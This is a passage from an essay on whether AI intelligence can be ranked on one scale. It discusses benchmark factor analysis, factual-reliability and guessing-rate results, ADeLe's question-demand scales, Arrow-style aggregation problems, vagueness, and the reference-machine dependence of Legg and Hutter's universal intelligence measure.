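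Krakauer reports that a single dimension explains less of the variation among newer AI models than among older ones. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later ones. He suggests that models have begun to specialise, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would produce a first component of about 60 per cent by chance.

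He also removed the general factor from the five test scores and found that most pairs of tests then correlated negatively, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But removing the factor would produce an average of about −0.25 whatever the models' abilities were. The five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so once he subtracts it, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model with a positive score on one test must have negative scores on others.

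After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, AI models' scores in competition mathematics correlated at 0.86 with their scores in PhD-level science, and their scores in school arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with those on short programming tasks. School arithmetic and PhD-level science correlated at only 0.47. This pattern is modest evidence for at least two abilities beneath the general one, though it comes from 19 models, none released after 2025.

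### First overall, but not at everything

Recent results give a more direct reason not to rely on one ranking of the leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how many they answer correctly. It also measures how often they guess on the questions that they can't answer correctly, when they could have declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed these leaders in April 2026:

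| Place | Most answers correct | Lowest guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort (57%) | Grok 4.20, version 2 (17%) |
| Second | GPT-5.5, high effort (56%) | Grok 4.20 (22%) |
| Third | Gemini 3 Pro (56%) | MiMo-V2.5-Pro (25%) |

No model appears in both columns. The models that got the most answers right weren't the ones that guessed least.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants from a model. Artificial Analysis also gives a single score for factual reliability, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Suppose one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines the rest. It scores 60 − 24 = 36. A second model answers 45 correctly and 2 wrongly, and scores 45 − 2 = 43. A student who will believe every answer is better off with the second model, but a researcher who checks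 every answer may prefer the first, because it gives her 15 more correct ones.

The single score can also hide how a model got it. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among 40 models with 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy. A low guessing rate is not impressive in itself, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

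Whether the guessing rate measures intelligence at all is debatable. Two students who know the same facts will guess at different rates if only one has been warned that wrong answers lose marks. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a model's false answer may come from a lack of knowledge or from too low a threshold for asserting things. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with profiles that measure such traits separately. A profile would show how much a model knows and how readily it guesses, and readers could decide whether knowing when not to guess is part of intelligence or a kind of caution.

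### Borrowing the dimensions from people

Anyone who draws up a profile has to choose its dimensions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, takes its dimensions from human psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It tests models in ten categories derived from the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5's profile was extremely uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

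The categories were developed independently of AI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes, fixing them in advance prevents anyone from dropping the ones in which a favoured system does badly. But Hendrycks and his colleagues chose the equal weights themselves, "to prioritize breadth". The human theory describes how abilities correlate in people, and it gives no reason to count each category for exactly a tenth. If mathematics had counted for 20 per cent and storing memories for nothing, GPT-5 would have scored 67.

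Another uncertainty is whether categories that fit people also fit machines. An adult who got full marks in mathematics but could not form new memories would probably have a brain injury. This profile was ordinary for language models in 2025, which learned mathematics in training and then stopped learning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the human categories but proposes other ways of averaging scores that take more account of unevenness. A different response is to ask whether the dimensions help predict what a model will get right.

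### Rating the questions

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) take this approach. They think some human categories, such as reasoning and comprehension, make sense for machines, but that working memory and processing speed reveal little about them. They also distrust factors extracted from a sample of models, because the factors can change whenever new models come out. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, they define a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance, on the assumption that all cognitive tasks have something in common.

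The method rates the questions before it assesses the models. It uses eighteen scales to describe what a question demands, from 0 for nothing to "5+" for the most difficult. Eleven of the scales concern abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five concern knowledge of different fields. The last two concern how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill. Ten easy sums marked as a single question, for example, need no better arithmetic than one, but they leave more room for a slip. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

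Zhou and colleagues intend each level to show roughly how large a group of people must be before it is 95 per cent certain that somebody in it can answer the question. The group would be about 1,000 people at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4. A story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, not knowing that Anne has moved it, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

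The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, at 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues say that "there is no ground truth in the levels" and that people are not the gold standard. They treat successful prediction as another way to check the ratings.

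Next they work out each model's abilities. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science at level 3, they take the questions that demand level 3 in natural science and no more than level 3 in anything else, and count how many the model gets right. They do the same at the other levels and fit a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

where *d* is the level that the question demands and *k* is the steepness of the curve. The model's ability, *a*, is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, *a* was 4.3 in natural science. If *k* were 1, it would succeed on about 79 per cent of questions at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 5.

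Unlike an ability, an average score depends on the mixture of questions. Llama got 62 per cent of these science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would bring its average below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. This distinction helps explain why one study reports that a model can reason and another that it can't. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 got 61.8 per cent on the easy half of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. The hard half mostly required reasoning at level 4, only one level above the easy half, but that was more than the model could usually manage.

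The 15 models had different patterns of strengths and weaknesses. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and with numbers, even when small. They also did better at understanding other minds, which surprised the researchers, though only about 300 questions tested this.

### How well do the ratings predict?

A profile can predict success directly. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a statistical program for each model on questions the model had already attempted, using only the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. The program then estimated the model's chance of success on other questions.

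They scored these predictions by the probability that the program had given a question the model got right a better chance than one it got wrong, so coin tossing would score 0.5. They compared their program with one that used the wording of the question and with a language model they had trained for the purpose. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
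|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the question's wording | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings work no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they work better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that the program wasn't trained on, the method based on wording does no better than chance.

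Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, puts the accuracy of predictions on new tasks at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o, which seems too high. In the study, the score for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks, and this score isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct.

Predictions were worse for models that reason step by step. Those for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, scored only 0.71 on new benchmarks. One likely reason is that the questions were too easy, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than o1, so describing them will require higher levels on the scales and harder questions. The questions were also all text, so they didn't test abilities such as finding one's way around a building.

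### Are the dimensions real or convenient?

Whether a model will get a new question right is a matter of fact, so if the ratings help predict it, they must reflect more than the rater's taste. Their usefulness doesn't depend on one particular rater either, since the predictions were almost as good when Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's ratings with those of another model, DeepSeek-V3.

But this doesn't show that there are exactly 19 things to rate, because shorter lists do nearly as well:

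| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader ones | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The 6 most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only unusualness, length and ease of guessing | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

A single difficulty rating predicts results quite well, as one would expect if models differ mostly along one dimension. Six ratings predict clearly better than one, so one dimension isn't enough. Using 19 ratings instead of six improves predictions on new benchmarks by almost nothing. The short list and the long one can both capture a real pattern, as Jones's and Brown's rules do for the same row of dots.

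Zhou and colleagues have a good reason to keep the long list of scales, because the most useful ratings differ from one family of models to another. Knowledge of natural science, for instance, was the fourth most useful for the DeepSeek models but wasn't in the top ten for OpenAI's or Meta's. A list shortened to suit today's models might therefore fail for later ones. However, this doesn't show that each scale corresponds to a separate ability inside every model.

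The predictions are also better evidence for the ratings of questions than for the profiles of models. The program that scored 0.84 did not use the profiles. When Zhou and colleagues predicted success by comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands, their best formula scored 0.76.

We also can't learn from prediction which dimensions are basic. Suppose a question rates 4 for logic and 2 for working with numbers. We could instead record the sum and the difference, 6 and 2, and anyone could recover the original ratings from them. A good enough program would predict equally well from either pair, although nobody would name an ability "logic plus numbers" or "logic minus numbers". Zhou and colleagues chose scales that people can understand, which is sensible if people are to use them, but a model needn't work in a way that matches our vocabulary.

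Changing one ability without changing the other would be better evidence that the two are distinct. The finding that knowledge grows mainly with size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improves logic even in small models, suggests that knowledge and logic are distinct in this way. But the 15 models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences caused which results. A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of the same model and train one on more chemistry texts and the other on more logic puzzles. If each copy improved only at what it was trained on, chemistry and logic would be separate abilities in that model, whatever we called them. If both copies improved equally at both, we would have reason to suspect that "chemistry" and "logic" were two names for one ability.

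## Can several dimensions be combined into one ranking?

Suppose experiments showed that logic and chemistry are separate abilities, and that one model is better at logic and another at chemistry. Both comparisons could be as factual as comparing two people's heights. To say which model is more intelligent overall, we also need an *aggregation rule*, which turns standings on several dimensions into one ranking.

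Sometimes it doesn't matter which rule we choose. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A system that scores 9 for reasoning and 5 for memory dominates a system that scores 5 for both. It will rank higher however we weight the two abilities, as long as both count for something.

This assumes that more is always better, which isn't true of everything we might measure. A model that answers every question, including those it knows nothing about, is no more sensible than one that never answers. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) suggest redescribing such a dimension as closeness to the ideal amount, but somebody then has to say what the ideal is.

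Dominance also leaves many pairs of people unordered. If four abilities are unrelated, the chance that one of two people is ahead on all four is 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5 per cent. With ten abilities it is 0.2 per cent. Human abilities are correlated, which makes dominance much more likely. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 and the scores are normally distributed, the chance is 2/(*n* + 1) for *n* tests, which is 40 per cent for four tests and 18 per cent for ten. So even with a strong general factor, each of two people will usually be ahead on at least one of ten tests.

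### One pair, several verdicts

Suppose system A scores 9 for reasoning and 2 for memory, while system B scores 5 for each. Neither dominates the other.

| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 11 | 10 | A |
| Add them, counting memory twice | 13 | 15 | B |
| Multiply the scores | 18 | 25 | B |
| Multiply them, counting reasoning twice | 162 | 125 | A |

Adding the scores for each ability lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Multiplying them penalises unevenness, so a system with no memory would score zero however well it reasoned. The better choice depends partly on how the abilities work together. If a system can't use its reasoning without remembering the problem, that is a reason to multiply.

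The choice of units can also change the ranking. If we mark memory out of 100 instead of 10, A's memory score becomes 20 and B's becomes 50. B now wins on the sum, by 55 to 29, although neither system has changed. B still wins on the product, by 250 to 180, because both products are ten times larger.

But the product depends on where zero is. If we add 10 to both of the original memory scores, as we might if the zero point were arbitrary, the products become 108 for A and 75 for B, so the order reverses. The sums become 21 and 20, so A stays ahead by one point. Adding scores therefore requires units that are comparable across dimensions, and multiplying them requires a true zero, but intelligence tests don't guarantee either.

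Testers often try to solve the problem of units by dividing each score by its standard deviation in some group of people. Suppose that in one group the standard deviation is 2 for reasoning and 1 for memory. A then gets 9/2 + 2/1 = 6.5 and B gets 5/2 + 5/1 = 7.5, so B is ahead. In another group, where both standard deviations are 1, A is ahead by 11 to 10. The ranking now depends on the choice of group instead of the choice of units.

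### Dimensions as voters

It would help to know whether one rule for combining dimensions is better than all the others, or whether any rule is good enough. D'Ambrosio and Hedden approach this question in *Multidimensional Adjectives* by comparing dimensions to voters. An aggregation rule combines the dimensions' rankings of systems into one ranking, as an election combines voters' rankings of candidates. The paper discusses words such as "healthy" and "athletic" and mentions "intelligent" only in passing, and Hedden and Nebel write about multidimensional concepts in general. Applying these results to intelligence is an inference, though a natural one if intelligence has several dimensions.

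In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of modest conditions. For dimensions of intelligence, they are:

- The rule uses only the order of the systems on each dimension, not the size of the gaps.
- It works whatever those orders turn out to be.
- It gives one overall ranking, perhaps with ties, that covers every pair and never runs in a circle.
- A system that is ahead of another on every dimension is ahead of it overall.
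- How two systems compare overall depends only on how those two compare on each dimension, and not on any third system.
- There is no single dimension on which being ahead always means being ahead overall.

*Arrow's theorem* is that no rule for ranking three or more systems on a finite number of dimensions satisfies all of these conditions.

Majority rule shows what goes wrong. Suppose we call one system more intelligent than another if it is ahead on most dimensions, and three systems have these positions:

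| Place | Reasoning | Memory | Spatial skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Middle | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

System X might beat system Y in reasoning and spatial skill, while Y beats Z in reasoning and memory, and Z beats X in memory and spatial skill. If winning on two of the three dimensions makes a system more intelligent, then X is more intelligent than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox about voting in 1785. It requires at least three systems.

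Arrow showed that the problem isn't limited to majority rule. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a proof that is easy to follow for three dimensions. It first shows that a rule must treat every pair of systems alike. Suppose X is ahead of Y in reasoning but behind in memory and spatial skill, and our rule puts X ahead overall. Suppose also that a third system, Z, is behind Y on everything. Z is behind X in reasoning too, but ahead of X in memory and spatial skill. Overall, X is ahead of Y and Y is ahead of Z, so X must be ahead of Z, even though X is better only in reasoning. If reasoning outweighs the other two dimensions for X and Y, it must also do so for X and Z, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

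Leaving ties aside, whenever the three dimensions disagree about a pair, one of them is outnumbered, and the rule must follow either that one or the other two. This choice is separate for reasoning, memory and spatial skill, so only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules remain. Under three of them, a single dimension always prevails. Another is majority rule, and another always follows the outnumbered dimension, which reverses the circle in the table.

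Each of the remaining three rules goes against one chosen dimension unless all three dimensions agree. Suppose the chosen dimension is reasoning, and the orders from best to worst are Z, Y, X in reasoning; Y, Z, X in memory; and Z, X, Y in spatial skill. The rule puts X above Y and Y above Z. But it also puts Z above X, because all three dimensions do, so there is a circle again. With five dimensions there are 32,768 rules, and D'Antoni proves that each of them either always follows one dimension or produces a circle for some set of orders.

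A panel of experts also faces the problem of combining dimensions into one ranking. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* (List 2002) considers several people who each rank the options on several dimensions. Even if their rankings on each dimension are similar enough for majority voting to work on that dimension, any procedure that meets Arrow-type conditions makes one dimension dominant over the others.

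### Which condition should go?

A system that is ahead on every dimension should rank ahead overall, but some proposals about the word "intelligent" break this condition. The linguist Galit Sassoon suggests that people count as intelligent if they reach some threshold on enough dimensions, and tentatively extends this to comparisons, so that whoever reaches more thresholds is more intelligent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that two people could reach all the same thresholds even though one scores higher on every dimension. If the threshold is 5 on each of two dimensions, for example, someone who scores 9 on both would count as no more intelligent than someone who scores 6 on both. This objection is decisive against the rule for comparisons, but thresholds may still be a sensible way to decide whether someone is intelligent at all.

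We could instead stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of orders. If systems always ranked in the same order on memory and spatial skill, majority rule would never produce a circle. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that people with extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning are unlikely, so we might accept a rule that couldn't handle them. But weaker versions of the requirement still lead to impossibility. Profiles that are unlikely in humans may also be ordinary for machines, as GPT-5's uneven profile was.

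Another possibility is to let other systems affect how two systems compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the *Borda count*, in which the best of four candidates in each voter's ranking gets 4 points, the next 3, and so on. Suppose four systems rank P, Q, R, S in both reasoning and spatial skill, and Q, P, R, S in memory. P gets 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 points and Q gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. Then engineers improve the memories of R and S, and the memory ranking becomes Q, R, S, P. P now has 9 points and Q still has 10, so Q ranks as more intelligent than P although neither has changed. This may be tolerable in a competition, where places matter, but it is hard to accept if intelligence is a fact about the systems themselves.

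Giving one dimension priority over all the others would avoid the theorem, but it would also give up the idea that intelligence has several dimensions. If reasoning had priority, for example, memory could matter only when two systems reasoned equally well.

### Circles and gaps

Someone could accept the circles and keep majority rule, which does have a claim to be special. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that uses nothing but order and satisfies four further conditions. One of these is that all voters count equally. Fairness requires this in an election, but as D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out, nobody owes fairness to dimensions, and reasoning may matter more than memory.

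Circles also make it impossible to pick the most intelligent system. Suppose a laboratory compares two of X, Y and Z and then compares the winner with the third. The system left out of the first comparison always wins. If the laboratory starts with X and Y, X beats Y but then loses to Z. Starting with Y and Z makes X the winner, and starting with X and Z makes Y the winner. A few philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, think "better than" can form circles, but most think no comparison can.

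A more popular option is to accept gaps in the ranking. We could call one system at least as intelligent as another only when it is at least as good on every dimension. Systems A and B would then be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is at least as intelligent as the other. Incomparable systems are not equally intelligent. If A and B were equal, any improvement to A would put it ahead of B. But if we raise A's memory score from 2 to 2.1, the new version is more intelligent than A and still incomparable with B.

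This rule leaves too many gaps. A system that scores 9 for reasoning and 4.9 for memory would be no more intelligent than B, just because it is a tenth of a point behind in memory. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, reject gaps altogether. They argue that for any comparative expression in natural language, if it makes sense to compare two things in that respect, then one is at least as tall, good or intelligent as the other. They think we need this principle to explain why several ordinary patterns of reasoning are valid. The principle conflicts with the views of many philosophers, especially in ethics.

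### More information, and more than one rule

The remaining option is to use more than the order on each dimension. We would have to compare gaps across dimensions, so that we can say A's lead in reasoning is larger than B's lead in memory, because the economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring gaps within each dimension isn't enough. With such comparisons, weighted sums satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions. If the dimensions have true zeros and no negative scores, we can use weighted products without comparing units across dimensions.

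We can also rank systems by their middle grade, if "excellent", "good" and "poor" mean the same for every dimension. A system that is excellent at reasoning, good at spatial tasks and poor at remembering is then good overall. But it is hard to say how good a memory must be to match good reasoning. Zhou and colleagues set a common standard by tying each level of their scales for test questions to how rare success would be among people, though what is rare among people may be easy for a machine.

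With enough information, then, we can have an overall ranking, but there are infinitely many ways to weight the dimensions, and Arrow's conditions give no reason to prefer any of them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden distinguish three situations. If no rule for combining the dimensions is acceptable, it is incoherent to talk of being more intelligent overall. If exactly one is acceptable, "more intelligent than" is precise. If several are, the phrase is vague. They think vagueness is the most likely outcome for words of this kind.

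Vagueness can affect comparisons of intelligence as well as the question of how clever one must be to count as intelligent. Suppose that the only acceptable rules are sums in which memory counts between once and twice as much as reasoning. Take a series of systems that all score 9 for reasoning, with memory scores that rise from 0 to 5 in steps of a tenth, and compare each with B, which scores 5 for both. If memory counts once, a system needs a memory score above 1 to be ahead of B. If memory counts twice, it needs more than 3. So systems below 1 are definitely less intelligent than B, systems above 3 are definitely more intelligent, and for those in between, such as system A with 2 for memory, the answer depends on the rule. It is as hard to believe that a tenth of a point could change the result here as it is in the series from thermostat to person.

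This isn't the same as saying that A and B are incomparable:

| Statement | If the comparison is vague | If they are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| A is at least as intelligent as B | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | False |
| B is at least as intelligent as A | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | False |
| One of them is at least as intelligent as the other | Definitely true | False |

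The last statement is definitely true on the vague reading because every acceptable sum either puts one of them ahead or makes them equal. D'Ambrosio and Hedden leave open which theory of vagueness is right, so someone who believes that vague terms have sharp but unknowable boundaries can say that one of the rules is correct but nobody can find out which.

The two readings are more similar than they seem. Suppose someone who believes in gaps gives up the strict rule, and instead calls one system at least as intelligent as another when that holds under every acceptable rule. She will then agree with someone who believes in vagueness about every comparison that is definitely true. They will disagree only about how to describe the other comparisons, and neither has a test that would show whether A or B is more intelligent.

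The vague reading helps explain some stubborn disagreements. If one person counts memory once and another counts it twice, they will disagree about A and B without either making an obvious mistake. Some linguists conclude that such comparisons are subjective. In *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales* (2018), Stephanie Solt reports an experiment in which adjectives fell into objective, subjective and mixed groups, which suggests that this kind of subjectivity is more widespread than those linguists had thought. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that any vague word lets people set its boundaries differently without obvious error. On their account, the two people may disagree about A and B, but somebody who put B ahead of a system with 9 for reasoning and 4 for memory would be wrong.

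### When the dimensions have different kinds of scale

So far we have assumed that all the dimensions have the same type of scale, but this is doubtful for intelligence. The number of digits someone can repeat has a true zero. A reasoning test might have meaningful gaps between scores but an arbitrary zero, and judges may only be able to rank people by originality. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to rule out any sensible way of combining such dimensions.

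Khmelnitskaya's theorem concerns dimensions that fall into two or more groups, where each group has its own type of scale and we can't compare scores across groups. It keeps most of Arrow's conditions and adds continuity and invariance. Continuity means that a system that is ahead of another stays ahead if their scores change by a small enough amount. Invariance means that the ranking stays the same when we change the numbers in any way the scales allow, such as by using different units. She proved that the ranking must then depend on one group of dimensions alone, and that the other groups can't be used even to break ties.

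Two dimensions are enough to show why. Suppose system M scores 0 for both reasoning and originality, where 0 is an arbitrary middling level, and system N scores 1 for reasoning and −1 for originality. If our rule puts N ahead, we can use the freedom in the scales to divide every reasoning score by 1,000 and multiply every originality score by 1,000. M still has 0 and 0, while N now has 0.001 and −1,000. By invariance, N must still be ahead, so even the tiniest advantage over M in reasoning outweighs an enormous disadvantage in originality. If the rule puts M ahead, the same argument shows that originality outweighs reasoning in this way. The rule can't rank them as equal either. If we double the reasoning scores and halve the originality scores, N's scores become 2 and −0.5, and a system with those scores must also equal M. But that system is better at both than one with 1 and −1, so they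 can't both be equal to M.

Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because the scores would need a true zero and no negative values. We could give up continuity and rank systems by reasoning first, using originality only to break ties. Hedden and Nebel think this is reasonable for a few concepts but too extreme for most, since no amount of originality could then make up for even the slightest shortfall in reasoning.

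Hedden and Nebel's own reply is that invariance assumes too strict a view of measurement. Nobody thinks a ranking should change when we switch from pounds to kilograms. But a number can double either because we halved the unit or because the thing itself doubled, and the number alone doesn't show which. Khmelnitskaya's condition requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases. Hedden and Nebel, who build on work by Michael Morreau and John Weymark, therefore replace the numbers with the quantities they stand for, such as 5 kg instead of 5. A system slightly better than M at reasoning and slightly less original is then a different system from one that is barely better at reasoning and vastly less original. There is no obvious reason why a rule that ranks one of them above M must also rank the other above M.

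The same reply applies to the problem with adding A's and B's scores. When we marked memory out of 100 but still counted each memory point as much as a reasoning point, we changed the rule, because each memory point now stood for a tenth as much memory. If we count each new memory point as a tenth of a reasoning point, the totals are 11 and 10 again.

Hedden and Nebel acknowledge that invariance has other possible defences. For example, some philosophers think only ratios between quantities are real, so that if everything doubled in mass, nothing would really have changed. But that theory is controversial and goes well beyond the truism about pounds and kilograms. I find no reason to accept it as a general constraint on intelligence.

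The reply shows that an overall ranking is possible, but not which one is right. Somebody still has to decide how many remembered digits are worth a given gain in reasoning. Originality is harder still to combine with other dimensions, because if judges can only put people in order, their judgements don't show how far apart those people are. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular rule. They regard having many possible rules as an advantage, since different concepts may need different ones, but it makes the concept of intelligence even vaguer.

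### What every acceptable rule agrees on

If one system dominates another, it ranks higher under every acceptable rule, provided that every dimension counts for something. A system that doesn't dominate can also rank higher under every acceptable rule if its lead is large enough. For example, a system with 9 for reasoning and 4 for memory doesn't dominate B, but if we add the scores, it is ahead by 13 to 10 when memory counts once and by 17 to 15 when memory counts twice. If we multiply them, it is ahead by 36 to 25 and by 144 to 125 respectively. Someone who accepts all these rules can say that this system is more intelligent than B without choosing one rule.

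The number of such truths depends on which rules are acceptable. If memory could count five times as much as reasoning, B would be ahead by 30 to 29, and the comparison would no longer be definite. A narrower range of weights settles more comparisons but needs more justification. A flight school could justify a narrow range by checking which weights best predict who learns to fly, but that would justify them only for choosing pilots.

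The ranking also depends on which dimensions are included. A person is ahead of a slime mould in reasoning, memory for events and use of language. If we add the ability to build an efficient network without a nervous system, the person is no longer ahead on every dimension. She may still rank higher under every acceptable rule, if none of them gives network-building much weight, but how much weight it should get depends on a judgement about what intelligence includes.

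## Can mathematics define intelligence without human judgement?

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without deciding which abilities it includes or how much each should count. Their measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's weighted success in every environment that a computer could simulate. The weight given to each environment comes from the theory of computation.

An agent here can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. In each turn, its environment sends it an observation and a reward, and it replies with an action. In one example, somebody tosses two coins each round, and the agent keeps them if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but a good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but an environment can give rewards for winning a game or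 solving a puzzle, so this covers many goals.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so an environment with simple rules has a low *K*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, from 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program to 1/2,048 for an 11-bit one.

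The limit on total reward means that no one has to choose how much to discount later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a little, while another explores for a long time and then earns more. Researchers often compare such agents by discounting later rewards, which requires them to pick a discount rate. Under the limit, each environment determines how much early and late rewards are worth.

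The weights need more defence. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth term is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer simple hypotheses to score higher on average.

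*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap. An agent that expects simple environments will do well on this measure because simple environments have most of the weight, but that doesn't show that the expectation would help it anywhere else.

The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have paid off scores higher, because doing so helps in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, weights them by the same rule, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and none could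 calculate the scores exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

Legg and Hutter say that their measure doesn't depend on any subjective criteria. They point out that all the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so computation doesn't seem to belong to one culture or species. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls the weighting "not an arbitrary choice". But a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter call this computer the *reference machine* and concede that changing it can change the relative intelligence of two agents.

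### Swapping two program lengths

Suppose we compare two agents in only two environments. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing in the second, while agent B does the reverse.

| | First environment | Second environment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference machine | 2 bits | 5 bits | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 |
| Another reference machine | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0.031 | 0.25 |

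Agent A scores eight times as high as agent B on the first machine and one-eighth as high on the second, though neither agent's behaviour changes.

Machines that disagree like this are easy to invent. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary computer and a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly no short program on that computer can print. He then defines a second computer that prints the string if its input is 0. If its input starts with 1, it skips the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer can still run every program, with one extra bit added, but the string's shortest program is now one bit long instead of about a million. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains that a similar trick can reverse which of two strings is simpler.

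### Only a constant apart

Computer scientists' standard answer is to require that a reference machine be *universal*, meaning it can imitate any other computer if we put a suitable translator in front of the program. If *c* is the length in bits of the longer of the two translators between a pair of machines, their values of *K* differ by at most *c* bits, whatever we are describing.

This is reassuring for long strings, since three bits hardly matter in a million. But *c* can be as large as we like for some pairs of machines, and it matters most for short programs, which have the largest weights. A difference of *c* bits changes a weight by a factor of 2ᶜ, so if *c* is 3, each weight in the example can change eightfold. The theorem then guarantees only that A's score stays at or above 0.25/8 = 0.031 and B's at or below 0.031 × 8 = 0.25, so the order could reverse. "A is more intelligent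 than B" is therefore not the kind of theorem that theorists in this field prove. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that they only prove theorems that are true whichever universal machine they choose.

The constant does little harm to a program that only makes predictions. If the program uses these weights to predict a sequence of bits that follows a fixed rule, an unsuitable reference machine may lead it to guess badly at first. But it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can learn from every mistake, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent's actions, however, affect what it observes, so it may never find out what is behind a door it doesn't open.

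### How the best agent can fail

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. Their main tool is to take any weighting that gives every computable environment some weight, shrink it to 1 per cent of its size, and give the other 99 per cent to one chosen environment. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is as universal as the old one. In their framework, choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing such a weighting.

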